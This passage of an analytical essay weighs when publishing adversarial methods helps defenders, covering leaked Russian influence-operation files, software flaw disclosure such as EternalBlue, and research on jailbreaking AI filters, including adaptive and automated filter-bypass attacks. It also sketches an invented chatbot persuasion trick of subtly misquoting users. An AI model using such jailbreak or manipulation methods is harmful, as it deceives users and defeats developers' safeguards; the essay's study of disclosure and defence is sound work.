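In 2024 European journalists obtained internal files from the SDA. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, a May 2025 report by Pamment and Tsurtsumia, studied more than 3,000 of them. It concluded that some Western analyses had overestimated Doppelganger's impact, that countermeasures had not worked as intended, and that the SDA had used them to strengthen its own position.

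Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins University professor who saw the files, wrote about them in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024). His main claim is that the West's own coverage gave the operation its biggest boost. Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024) discuss this claim in a podcast. EU DisinfoLab, which did much to publicise Doppelganger, now recommends Rid's article to its readers.

A second leak contains examples. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) examines several dozen files and chat messages from a system that both SDA staff and officials of the Russian presidential administration used. One file concerns an operation in September 2025 in which a group left pigs' heads outside nine mosques and Islamic centres in and around Paris. The file ends with a long list of articles about the incident and a boast that the world's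 media had covered it widely. In a chat about another act of vandalism, in Germany, a user told a senior official that the broadcaster Deutsche Welle was "writing about us".

The files also record corrections. One describes a false story that Armenia's prime minister had bought a villa in Marseille, and lists the reactions in local media. gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* notes that such reports emphasise debunks and how many people they reached. The researchers attribute these particular reports to a related operation, Storm-1516. An operator might record debunks to learn from them, but a contractor can also count the debunks' readers in its total audience.

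Most of the coverage in these examples was about the vandalism or the false claim, and the journalists often didn't yet know who was responsible. According to one leaked message, a goal of this work is "the image of a superpower", which becomes stronger the more influence campaigns Russia takes part in. For someone with this goal, an article that blames Moscow can also count as a success.

It is less clear whether the boasts convince the officials who pay for the work. The files record what contractors and officials told each other, and officials may discount a contractor's claims about its own work. Many of the files also lack a clear author. The SDA was still working for the Kremlin in 2025 after three sets of sanctions, so the officials paying it evidently didn't see exposure as a reason to drop it. They may have been pleased with the publicity, or they may have had no better contractor.

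After the SDA's own files leaked, Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in the presidential administration, prepared questions for the SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, including why he had taken notes at closed meetings and whether he worked for a foreign intelligence service. By June 2025 staff were physically disconnecting the webcams and microphones in office laptops, and someone was reporting Gambashidze's movements to Zakharova. The publication of internal documents seems to have made the SDA's employer distrust it, which debunks of its fake articles had not done.

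### What exposure makes possible

Exposing an operation often matters because other defenders can use the findings. Facebook's small discovery in 2019 led the Atlantic Council and Graphika to the rest of Secondary Infektion. Colley points out that platforms need evidence of who is behind an account network before they remove it, and governments need it for sanctions and prosecutions. Investigators can share this evidence with platforms and governments privately, but publishing it lets other researchers check and add to it.

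Naming individuals may also make it harder to recruit staff. In May 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on 49 people who worked for the SDA, including writers, translators and video makers. A state can easily replace a web address, but a translator who wants to travel or work abroad may be reluctant to take such a job. Colley thinks sanctions could plausibly deter individuals but are much less likely to deter a well-funded state.

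Exposure does the most damage to things that take a long time to rebuild, which is consistent with the model of surprise. In 2024 the United States indicted two RT employees over $10 million that RT had secretly paid to Tenet Media, a company that made videos for American audiences. Tenet closed, and its YouTube channel, which had 316,000 subscribers, disappeared. A new channel would have to win those subscribers again, whereas Doppelganger's operators could replace an abandoned Facebook page almost immediately.

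Fake news sites are also easy to replace. In early 2025 researchers exposed about 100 fake news sites that Storm-1516 had built for Germany's federal election. For Moldova's election later that year, the operators set up at least 175 sites, some of them probably to spread material from other pro-Russian outlets. For most other stories, they now build a separate site and then abandon it. This limits what investigators can find from any one site, but the operators also give up the chance to build a regular readership.

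### When a debunk reaches more people than the fake

A newspaper article can easily give an unsuccessful fake its largest audience. Suppose all of the roughly 104 people who clicked on an average Doppelganger campaign believed it, which is surely an overestimate. If a newspaper with 20,000 readers debunks the story, the article would create as many new believers as the fake did by misleading only about 0.5% of those readers. Fact-checks make most readers less likely to believe a claim, but readers who had never heard the claim didn't believe it to begin with.

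The article could protect readers if they meet the claim again, and it may also help them recognise the next fake website. Reporters can explain how to spot a copied news site without repeating the false story it carried, so reporting on the method risks less than debunking each claim.

Some investigators have changed what they publish for this reason. ISD now recommends reporting on Overload only if real users engage with it, if the operators change tactics, or if a large dataset could help people detect its content. CheckFirst advises journalists who cover one of the fakes to explain the campaign behind it. The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bots launch disinfo campaign claiming Ukraine runs “secret prisons”* withheld links to the original posts, although it described several of the false claims in detail.

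ISD's rule is hard to follow because the operators inflate their view counts and a story can spread before anyone has checked who is really watching. Silence would have done little to contain the false story that President Zelensky had bought his mother an apartment in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes a video with millions of views, and an internal Russian report claimed 86 million. Once a story is that popular, a correction mostly reaches people who might have heard the story anyway.

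### News of meddling and public trust

ISD also urges caution because even accurate reports of foreign interference can make people doubt an election or the news in general, though it did not test this. *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, provides some experimental evidence. Americans who read about foreign interference were more likely to lose faith in democracy if the foreign power had sided with the opposing party than if it had helped their own. Even modest forms of interference divided people along party lines.

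Emily Van Duyn and Jessica Collier found in *Priming and Fake News* (2019) that people who had read what prominent figures said about fake news trusted the media less and were worse at identifying real news. Some lessons about misinformation produce a similar general distrust.

Neither experiment tested a report about an operation that hardly anybody saw. A reader who learns that Russia copied a newspaper's website and got 104 clicks may feel more reassured than one who reads only that Russia is attacking the election. It is also reasonable to trust an election somewhat less if a foreign power has interfered with it. Reports should describe an operation's reach as well as its existence, to avoid causing more alarm than the facts justify. Carey and colleagues' experiments suggest that explaining how officials protect the vote would also help.

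### What researchers know about the adversary's decisions

Colley's review, published in July 2026, covers English-language reports and articles published since 2016. It finds that removing accounts and content can reduce an operation's spread in the short term, and that operators lose time and money rebuilding. But Doppelganger and Spamouflage, a large Chinese operation, both continued at scale after major removals. Colley adopts Miguel and colleagues' conclusion that slowdowns are more likely than shutdowns, and thinks both operations received far more attention than their limited impact warranted.

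There is hardly any research on how exposure affects what adversaries decide to do. Governments rarely admit that exposure changed their minds, and if an operation never happens, nobody can show that fear of exposure was the reason. Platforms hold most of the data on what operators do after a removal, and they share little of it. Researchers also prefer questions they can study with experiments, such as how people respond to a fact-check, and they can't randomly choose which Kremlin operations to expose.

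Even Taiwan, which combines fact-checking and media education with prosecutions and limits on foreign ownership of the media, has little evidence that these measures deter China. Colley still argues that governments should keep sanctions and prosecutions as options, because their effects may add up even if no single measure is enough. That is plausible, but few sources could test it. The leaked files are among them, but they come from one contractor and the officials who oversee it, so they show more about how the SDA reported its work than about how the Kremlin weighed those effects.

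## Published software flaws and AI jailbreaks

Exposing the Russian operations barely changed their audience, so the operators could try again from a new website. A software maker, by contrast, can remove the weakness that a method depends on, as the British telephone companies did with the open line. The attack then fails against every repaired computer, however many people know about it. But some owners install repairs late or never, so attackers who read about a flaw can still find computers to use it on.

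### From discovery to installation

Someone who discovers a flaw in a program reports it privately to the program's maintainers. The maintainers write a corrected version, called a patch, and publish it with a description of the flaw, which gets a catalogue number known as a CVE. Everyone who runs the program then has to install the patch. Security researchers call this process coordinated disclosure, and the agreed period of silence before publication an embargo.

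Attackers may find the same flaw at any point. To use it, they need an *exploit*, which is code or a specially built request that makes the program misbehave. A *zero-day* attack uses a flaw that is not yet public.

A patch reveals much of the flaw even if the maintainers don't explain it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong. They routinely do this within hours, according to *PHP2Shell*, a post by Fastly, a company that carries and filters web traffic. A rule that blocks the attack across a large network can also reveal the flaw, since outsiders can test which requests still get through. So with widely used software, defenders can keep a flaw secret only until they start to repair it.

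A flaw can do more damage after a fix is released than before. In an invented example, a flaw affects a million machines, and one skilled group secretly uses it on 100 of them a month, succeeding half the time. After the flaw is published, imitators with cruder tools try all million machines every month and break into 1% of the unrepaired ones.

| | Unrepaired machines | Machines attacked in a month | Break-ins |
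| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before publication | 1,000,000 | 100 | 50 |
| First month afterwards | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |
| A year afterwards | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 500 |

After a year, 95% of the machines are immune and the success rate per attempt has fallen from 50% to 0.05%, but there are still ten times as many break-ins as when the flaw was secret. The average loss per break-in may well be lower, though, because the victims are different. The group that knew the secret could pick the 100 most valuable machines, and their owners could do nothing to stop it, whereas after publication any owner who installs the patch is safe.

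### Attacks before and after publication

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras measured the change using records of when files appeared on 11 million real computers. They checked whether malicious files that exploited known flaws had appeared before those flaws became public. They found such early attacks for 18 flaws, 11 of which were not previously known to have been attacked early. These "zero-day" attacks lasted 312 days on average, according to the abstract posted on the Full Disclosure mailing list. Some went unnoticed for up to two and a half years, according to the two researchers' *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013).

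After software flaws were published, attacks rose as much as 100,000-fold. Most of the increase came within 30 days, according to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Attacks Thrive for Months Before Disclosure*.

The 100,000-fold increase is the largest, not a typical one, and it could have started from a very small number, such as three attacks rising to 300,000. The method probably also missed some early attacks, because it relied on files that antivirus companies had learned to recognise, and a file used against a handful of targets may never have reached them. The figures count attacks whether or not they did damage. Even so, an increase this large is hard to explain without a great deal of copying.

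Attackers who copy a published exploit also have little reason to look for a new one while the old one still works. According to research cited in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018), attackers keep using an exploit for up to two or three years before they replace it on a large scale. But they exploit only about 15% of published flaws, according to the same article. For most flaws, publication leads to a repair and no known attacks.

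### Whether publicity speeds up repair

Publishing a flaw could also lead software vendors to fix it faster, since customers and journalists start asking about it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects patched faster than closed-source vendors.

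The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about evidence in software engineering, plotted the same data on how long flaws went unpatched and questioned the popular belief that publicity puts pressure on vendors. A simple plot can mislead, because flaws that people publish immediately may be harder to fix or belong to slower companies. Arora and colleagues' estimate depends on how well they adjusted for such differences. The records date from 2001 to 2003, when many companies had no regular process for handling reports, so pressure may have less effect today.

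Getting a patch 29 days sooner may not justify publishing the flaw. If the patch would have taken 60 days in private and takes 31 in public, customers spend those 31 days with a flaw that they can't repair and that attackers know about. Publishing is worth that risk only if attackers were already using the flaw or would soon have found it.

### How soon attackers follow

Attackers often know about a flaw before it is published. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers flaws known to have been exploited. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 23.4% of them on or before the day the CVE was published, down from 28.9% in 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Publication can't have caused the attacks that came before it, and for those flaws it mostly helps defenders catch up. However, the CVE date doesn't always show when a flaw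 became public. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that some flaws had appeared in public advisories before they received a CVE number.

Google's figures look far worse, but they are means and count from the patch, not the CVE. The mean time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025, as reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that attacks start before the patch. A few long secret campaigns can pull the mean below zero even if most attackers wait for the patch. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws 20 days after the patch and a tenth 250 days before it, the mean is −7 days and the median is 20.

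AI has made flaws much easier to find, but so far the number of exploited flaws has not risen in proportion. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws with AI. These had led to 126 published CVEs, and VulnCheck could confirm attacks on only one. Garrity thinks the strongest models currently give defenders the advantage. However, many of the findings are still private, and the median time to exploitation is 80 days, so attackers have had little time to exploit recent ones.

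Organisations are taking longer to patch flaws that attackers already use, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

### EternalBlue in 2017

The best-known case of too few people installing a patch involves EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) built for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The NSA reportedly used it in secret for more than five years and warned Microsoft after learning that somebody had stolen it. Microsoft published a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the working exploit online.

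The WannaCry program began spreading on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It used EternalBlue to copy itself between computers, locked their files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. Britain's National Audit Office found that all the infected NHS organisations had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Microsoft made a patch for the long-retired Windows XP freely available only after the attack had begun.

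In June another program, NotPetya, used the same exploit and did even more damage, which the White House put at about $10 billion. It also stole passwords, so it could spread from one unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network. Fixing a flaw blocks the method that relies on it, but an intruder may still be able to use other methods from another computer on the network.

The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, so the copiers were states. They could presumably have developed their own tools, but the leak saved them the work. Skilled attackers could have worked out the flaw from Microsoft's patch, but the Shadow Brokers gave everyone a finished tool that worked on many Windows machines with little adjustment. The patch's one-month head start still mattered a great deal, because without it WannaCry could have spread even to computers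 whose owners had installed every update.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Its maintainers had an early warning in 2024, when a developer noticed that PHP could mishandle its own data after running out of memory. Work on a fix stalled because nobody knew how to exploit the flaw and every proposed fix had drawbacks (@IT, *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, 2026).

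On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security company, privately reported a way to exploit the problem to run code on someone else's server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Another company, Wiz, reported a second way to exploit it two weeks later. AI tools helped with the investigation. Two reports in one day suggest that flaws may now stay secret for less time than Axelrod and Iliev's browser figures implied, although both teams were searching the same program at the same time.

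The maintainers spent ten weeks on the fix and gave it in advance to the groups that package PHP for users. They planned to publish on 22 October, but things did not go as planned. The following account comes mostly from the PHP Foundation's later description and from Fastly.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 17 October | An attacker tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
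| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers spread online, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces that the patch will come a day early |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly posts a video of its exploit working |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The company Chainguard publishes software that contains the repair |
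| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP publishes the patch |

A self-employed consultant who wanted to alert other PHP users was among those who spread the numbers. The consultant later apologised, saying a contact had said there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard's chief executive defended the company's early release, which was open to everyone, not only customers. An embargo depends on each person passing on the condition along with the news, and the tools don't help much. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (August 2026) notes that the private reporting form on GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code, has no field for an embargo or a publication date.

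The attack on 17 October came before any of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the information. Somebody may have leaked it privately, or the attacker may have found the flaw independently.

After that, attempts rose much as they had in Bilge and Dumitras's data. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before publication, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours and eventually millions. Some of the traffic was harmless. About a third of the 250,000 requests Fastly stored from tools named after the flaws were labelled as defensive checks. Defenders were also sharing two patterns meant to identify the attack, but over 98% of the requests matching them came from an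 unrelated campaign.

### Millions of attempts and few known break-ins

The first confirmed successful attacks, on 24 October, hit decoy servers that the researcher Adel Karimi had set up to be easy targets. Marcus Hutchins, who had halted the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, confirmed Karimi's analysis, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*. By the afternoon of 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation. The security firm Unit 42 had also withdrawn its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

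That day another firm, Dream, reported real victims. Attackers whom it identified as Chinese had broken into 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and one management server in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Many of the firewalls' owners may not have known that a firewall's control page can run on PHP. The attackers combined the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw that had been public since May, and took complete control in under 15 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). They found about 19,000 devices and picked 240 as targets, according to a Kaspersky analysis cited in @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026).

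ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* still reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins three weeks after the patch. About a month after the patch, the firewall attacks remained the most serious documented case in Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*.

Quick patching can explain only part of this. The security company Censys had seen about 42.3 million vulnerable PHP services, and fewer than a quarter of them, 9.9 million, had updated to a safe version by 26 October. About 4.3 million updated on each of 22 and 23 October, but the daily number then fell to about 346,000. Two weeks after the patch, roughly 29 million services still appeared vulnerable.

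Many vulnerable PHP services had no easy way to update. According to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*, about 24 million services ran PHP 8.1 or older, which the maintainers no longer support, and only about 8.8 million vulnerable services could simply switch to a finished release. For three older versions, PHP's maintainers published corrections that users had to build into the program themselves. These counts are rough because some Linux suppliers repair PHP without changing its version number, which makes safe machines look vulnerable, and more than half of all PHP services hide their version.

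The difficulty of the attack probably mattered more. An exploit has to match how PHP has arranged its data in the target's memory, which varies with the build, the added components and the website's own code. A wrong guess usually just crashes the process. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes an experiment in which the strongest AI models adapted an exploit to a new target within hours, while the freely downloadable models tested failed. Hacktron, which sells security services, expects the gap between the two groups of models to narrow. Another firm, Trail of Bits, has not published its own exploit, which its chief executive calls reliable on ordinary servers.

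The material published in October was a description of the weakness, a video and many sample exploits, most of which didn't work, whereas EternalBlue was published as a finished tool. How many people read about a flaw therefore matters less than how many can turn the description into an attack, and AI may quickly increase the number who can.

The count of break-ins may be low partly because some went undetected. One version of the attack reads passwords and keys out of a server's memory without installing anything, so the owner finds no trace, and the stolen passwords can still work after the server is patched. The alarm also led the Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia to go offline as a precaution, along with the Australian cyber security website that carried advice on the flaws.

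### Training AI models on known jailbreaks

PHP's maintainers could at least find the faulty code and change it. Developers of AI models usually can't do this for a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do what they trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. The model learned to refuse from examples, and people can word or disguise a request in ways the examples didn't cover.

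Developers can respond by training the model on known jailbreaks, paired with the refusals it should have given. They can also add a *filter*, a separate model that reads the user's messages, and often the answers too, and blocks the dangerous ones. Retraining a filter is quicker because the main model stays as it is.

*Rapid Response* (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from very few examples. The researchers took one or more examples of each kind of jailbreak, had another AI model write many variations on them, which the study calls *proliferation*, and trained the filter on the results. They then tested it on new jailbreaks of the same kinds and on others that differed from the training examples.

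After seeing one example of each kind of jailbreak, the best filter cut the success rate of similar jailbreaks more than 240-fold and that of less similar ones more than 15-fold. It also refused slightly more harmless requests. If a method had worked 48% of the time, a 240-fold reduction would lower its success rate to 0.2%, and a 15-fold reduction would lower it to 3.2%. Publishing one example of a jailbreak can therefore help a developer block many others, although a private report would supply the same example.

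At a success rate of 3.2% per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.2%, the chance is 18%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can close the account of someone who keeps setting off the filter. Still, a low average success rate isn't enough protection for a company that faces thousands of determined users.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic described more ambitious filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote rules about what the model may and may not discuss, and had AI models generate training examples from the rules in many styles and languages. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight, and one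 of them used a single method for every question. Someone who publishes such a method can save others the work of finding one.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most tests of AI defences use attacks that existed before the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, using both automated search and human attackers. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the 12 had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Some were designed to stop instructions hidden in documents rather than jailbreaks, and several were research prototypes that a company would not rely on alone. Still, the result shows that a defence can score well against older attacks and fail against ones adapted to it.

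Stronger commercial filters can also be bypassed. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), by Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack whose only feedback is whether the filter blocked each attempt. The attack found methods that worked broadly against Anthropic's filters and also got past a filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. But it triggered the filter many times, so a company that monitors patterns across many requests could notice the search before it succeeds. Once the search is over, others can use the methods it found without triggering those blocks.

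Repairs do make new jailbreaks harder to find. The same institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a broadly effective jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. They also found such jailbreaks in every system they tested. A seven-hour search may discourage a curious amateur but probably not a well-funded group, and the added difficulty does not protect against a jailbreak that someone has already found and posted.

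### How long published jailbreaks keep working

In an early study of this, *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in about 95% of attempts, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. These five were the most effective in the collection, so the typical jailbreak probably didn't last as long. Developers also had few separate filters then, and both models are now long out of date.

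How long a jailbreak works depends heavily on where the model runs. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, one update protects every user at once, so no users are left waiting for a patch, as the 29 million PHP services were. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't change their copies. A published jailbreak will work on such a copy for as long as anybody keeps it, and the owner can leave out any filter or retrain the model not to refuse.

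| | Software flaw | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of a downloaded model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can repair it | The maker writes a patch, and each owner installs it | The developer | Only the person who runs the copy |
| How completely | Usually fully, for that flaw | Mostly for close variants, less for new methods | Not at all if that person doesn't want it |
| How fast | Ten weeks for PHP's patch, then weeks to years for installation | As soon as the developer updates the filter or model | No deadline |
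| What a copier needs | Often skill, unless a finished exploit is public | Usually just the text | Usually just the text |

The last row shows why jailbreaks are more like EternalBlue than like the PHP flaws. Most readers could not easily turn a description of how PHP mishandles memory into a working attack, but the full text of a jailbreak is already one. General descriptions of jailbreaks fall somewhere in between, because a reader still has to write the actual text. AI models can help with that, just as they helped the *Rapid Response* researchers produce variations for the defence. The developer of a hosted model needs to learn about a jailbreak only once to protect all users, but has to learn about each new jailbreak too.

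## Rules for publishing research on adversarial methods

Someone who finds a new jailbreak, software flaw or way of persuading people has to decide whom to tell and how much to say. If adversaries don't have the method yet, publishing a description may give it to them.

### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research does more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent misuse. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a paper that fails their test may still be worth publishing.

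Publishing research matters less if attackers would have discovered the same knowledge themselves or learned it from each other. Researchers often also argue that another team would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what they would want the whole field to do, because otherwise every team can use the others as an excuse. This makes sense for a field writing its rules, but a researcher who knows that a rival's paper will appear next week does little extra harm by publishing too.

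Attackers can use published research only if they understand it and have the other resources they need, such as money or equipment. Research meant for defence can help them too, since a description of a detector shows them what to avoid.

Defenders, too, may already know about the problem. If they don't, the benefit of publishing depends on how many people will start to work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it spreads. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and each building's owner would have had to do that separately. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where people routinely publish flaws.

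Shevlane and Dafoe argue that moderately skilled attackers gain the most from a publication, because the least skilled can't use it and the most skilled would have found the method anyway. The next table uses invented figures for a group of researchers who can publish either a general description of a method or a finished tool.

| Attackers' skill | Number of attackers | Would find the method alone | Could use a description | Could use a tool |
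| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 900 | 0% | 2% | 50% |
| Middling | 100 | 5% | 60% | 95% |
| High | 10 | 80% | 90% | 100% |

If the researchers stay silent, 13 attackers will have the method. Publishing a description raises the number to 87, and 55 of the 74 newcomers have middling skill. Publishing a tool raises it to 555, and most of the newcomers are then unskilled, although an individual attacker of middling skill still gains the most. The table shows the number of attackers, not the damage they do, and one skilled group may do more harm than hundreds of amateurs.

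AI has probably changed these percentages since 2020. If AI can turn a published description into a working attack, publishing is more dangerous. But withholding a description is also less useful if AI can find the same method independently.

### Software habits and AI research

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them pointed out that people who report software flaws often wait only about a month before making them public.

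Shevlane and Dafoe warn against applying computer security's publication rules to AI research. Software makers can often fix a flaw completely within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet, but many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are much harder to change. For example, criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody would want to give up. Detection may not help much either, because it could mean monitoring everybody's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors.

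They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, based on examples rather than measurements. Some later evidence fits this conclusion less well. Warnings helped people resist AI persuaders. Many owners of PHP servers were slow to install the patch, while the developer of a hosted AI model can protect every user against a known jailbreak at once. Whether one organisation can apply the fix for everybody therefore seems to matter more than whether the weakness is in software or AI.

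### Traps, terrorists and captured documents

Programmers often say that secrecy doesn't make a system secure, while soldiers often say that disclosure helps the enemy. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) reconciles these views by separating how much disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
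| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

The hardest cases are those where disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot. Defenders then have a reason to share the information with each other and keep it from everyone else. Most of the methods in the earlier sections are of this kind.

Swire's (2001) draft article *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* uses a pit hidden under leaves to explain when secrecy helps a defence. The first trespasser may fall in, but a survivor can tell everyone else where the pit is. Secrecy therefore protects a defence that attackers meet only once, but does little for one they can easily test many times, as they can with mass-market software.

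A fraudster's script works in much the same way as the pit that Swire's defender uses to trap trespassers. Each householder who has never heard of the script is like a first-time trespasser, and a newspaper article lets people learn from an earlier victim's experience. Swire also notes that a defender can move the pits between attacks, much as adversaries change their methods. A hidden camera is different because the people it films never find out about it. If a persuasion method also goes unnoticed, its targets can't learn from experience, and publication may be the only way to warn them.

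Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, ask when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They distinguish three kinds:

- Organisational information shows how terrorists operate. The US Defense Department holds more than a million documents captured in Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere. Terrorists could read them to find problems in their own organisations.
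- General information has ordinary uses but can reveal unknown weaknesses. In 2003 a doctoral student, Sean Gorman, used public sources to map America's fibre-optic network and found its choke points.
- Target-specific information describes known weaknesses. Official reports on poor defences at nuclear power plants helped to overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

Their rule for organisational information is to publish it if society can make better use of it than the terrorists can. They think society usually can, because many outside analysts will study the documents, while the terrorist groups have only a few thinkers. But an adversary can also learn about itself from an exposure. For example, the leaked Social Design Agency files gave the Kremlin reasons to question its own contractor.

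For the other two kinds, according to Shevlane and Dafoe's summary, the answer depends on how likely attackers are to already have the information and on how well the government can use what is published to fix weaknesses. Publishing a power plant's weakness, for example, does good only if someone then fixes it.

### From silence to full detail

A researcher can choose among several levels of disclosure, and can combine them.

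| What the researcher releases | What defenders can do with it | What adversaries and copiers gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only that a method exists | Take general precautions, ask for more | A reason to search |
| Its general type | Warn people, look for examples | A direction for the search |
| A defence without the attack | Protect themselves at once | Whatever they can infer from the defence |
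| Full details, in private, to those who can repair it | Repair it quietly | Nothing, unless it leaks |
| Full details after a delay | Repair it first, then check the claim | Late access, useful against anyone still unprotected |
| Full details immediately | Start work, with no head start | Everything |

Publishing a defence without the attack seems like the best option when it is possible. Often it isn't, because a software patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, and a lesson on how to recognise a trick usually explains the trick. Publishing only the defence works best when defenders can replace the weak part without knowing what is wrong with it.

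*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. The slower spread under limited disclosure helps only if defenders use the extra time to protect their systems.

The Shostack + Friends Blog (2013) suggests that defenders should keep a random 20–50% of past attacks secret and publish the rest after a random delay, once they have cleaned up. The adversary then can't treat silence as proof that an attack went unnoticed. As in the Allies' lottery between Calais and Normandy, the defender can announce the rule without giving away any particular case. The drawback is that targets hear nothing about the attacks that stay secret.

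### A newly found persuasion technique

Suppose researchers discover that a chatbot changes more minds if it quotes people's earlier words back to them, slightly altered to make it seem that they already half agree with it. (This example is invented.) The researchers have the exact instructions they gave the chatbot and data on which alterations people fail to notice.

A state agency that tests thousands of messages might find this method without help, but a small gang of fraudsters probably wouldn't. Once they read about it, they could use it by typing one sentence of instructions into a chatbot, so even a general description would help attackers with very little skill.

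There is also a good defence, because a program can compare each supposed quotation with the record of the conversation and flag any that don't match. It should raise few false alarms, since misquotation serves no honest purpose. The developers of the main hosted chatbots could add this check for all their users, but people using a chatbot that someone else runs on a downloaded model would have to scroll up and check for themselves.

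The rule from the first section shows how much this difference matters. Successes fall only if attempts grow by a factor of less than 1/*r*. Suppose a public warning halves the technique's success among people who read it, but only 10% of targets read it. The overall success rate then falls by 5%, and a rise in use of little more than 5% would cancel the benefit. Suppose instead that 80% of the conversations run on hosted chatbots and the check stops 90% of the misquotations there. The success rate then falls by 72%, and use could grow to about three and a half times its original level before the public was worse off. That figure is optimistic, because persuaders who learn about the check can move to downloaded models.

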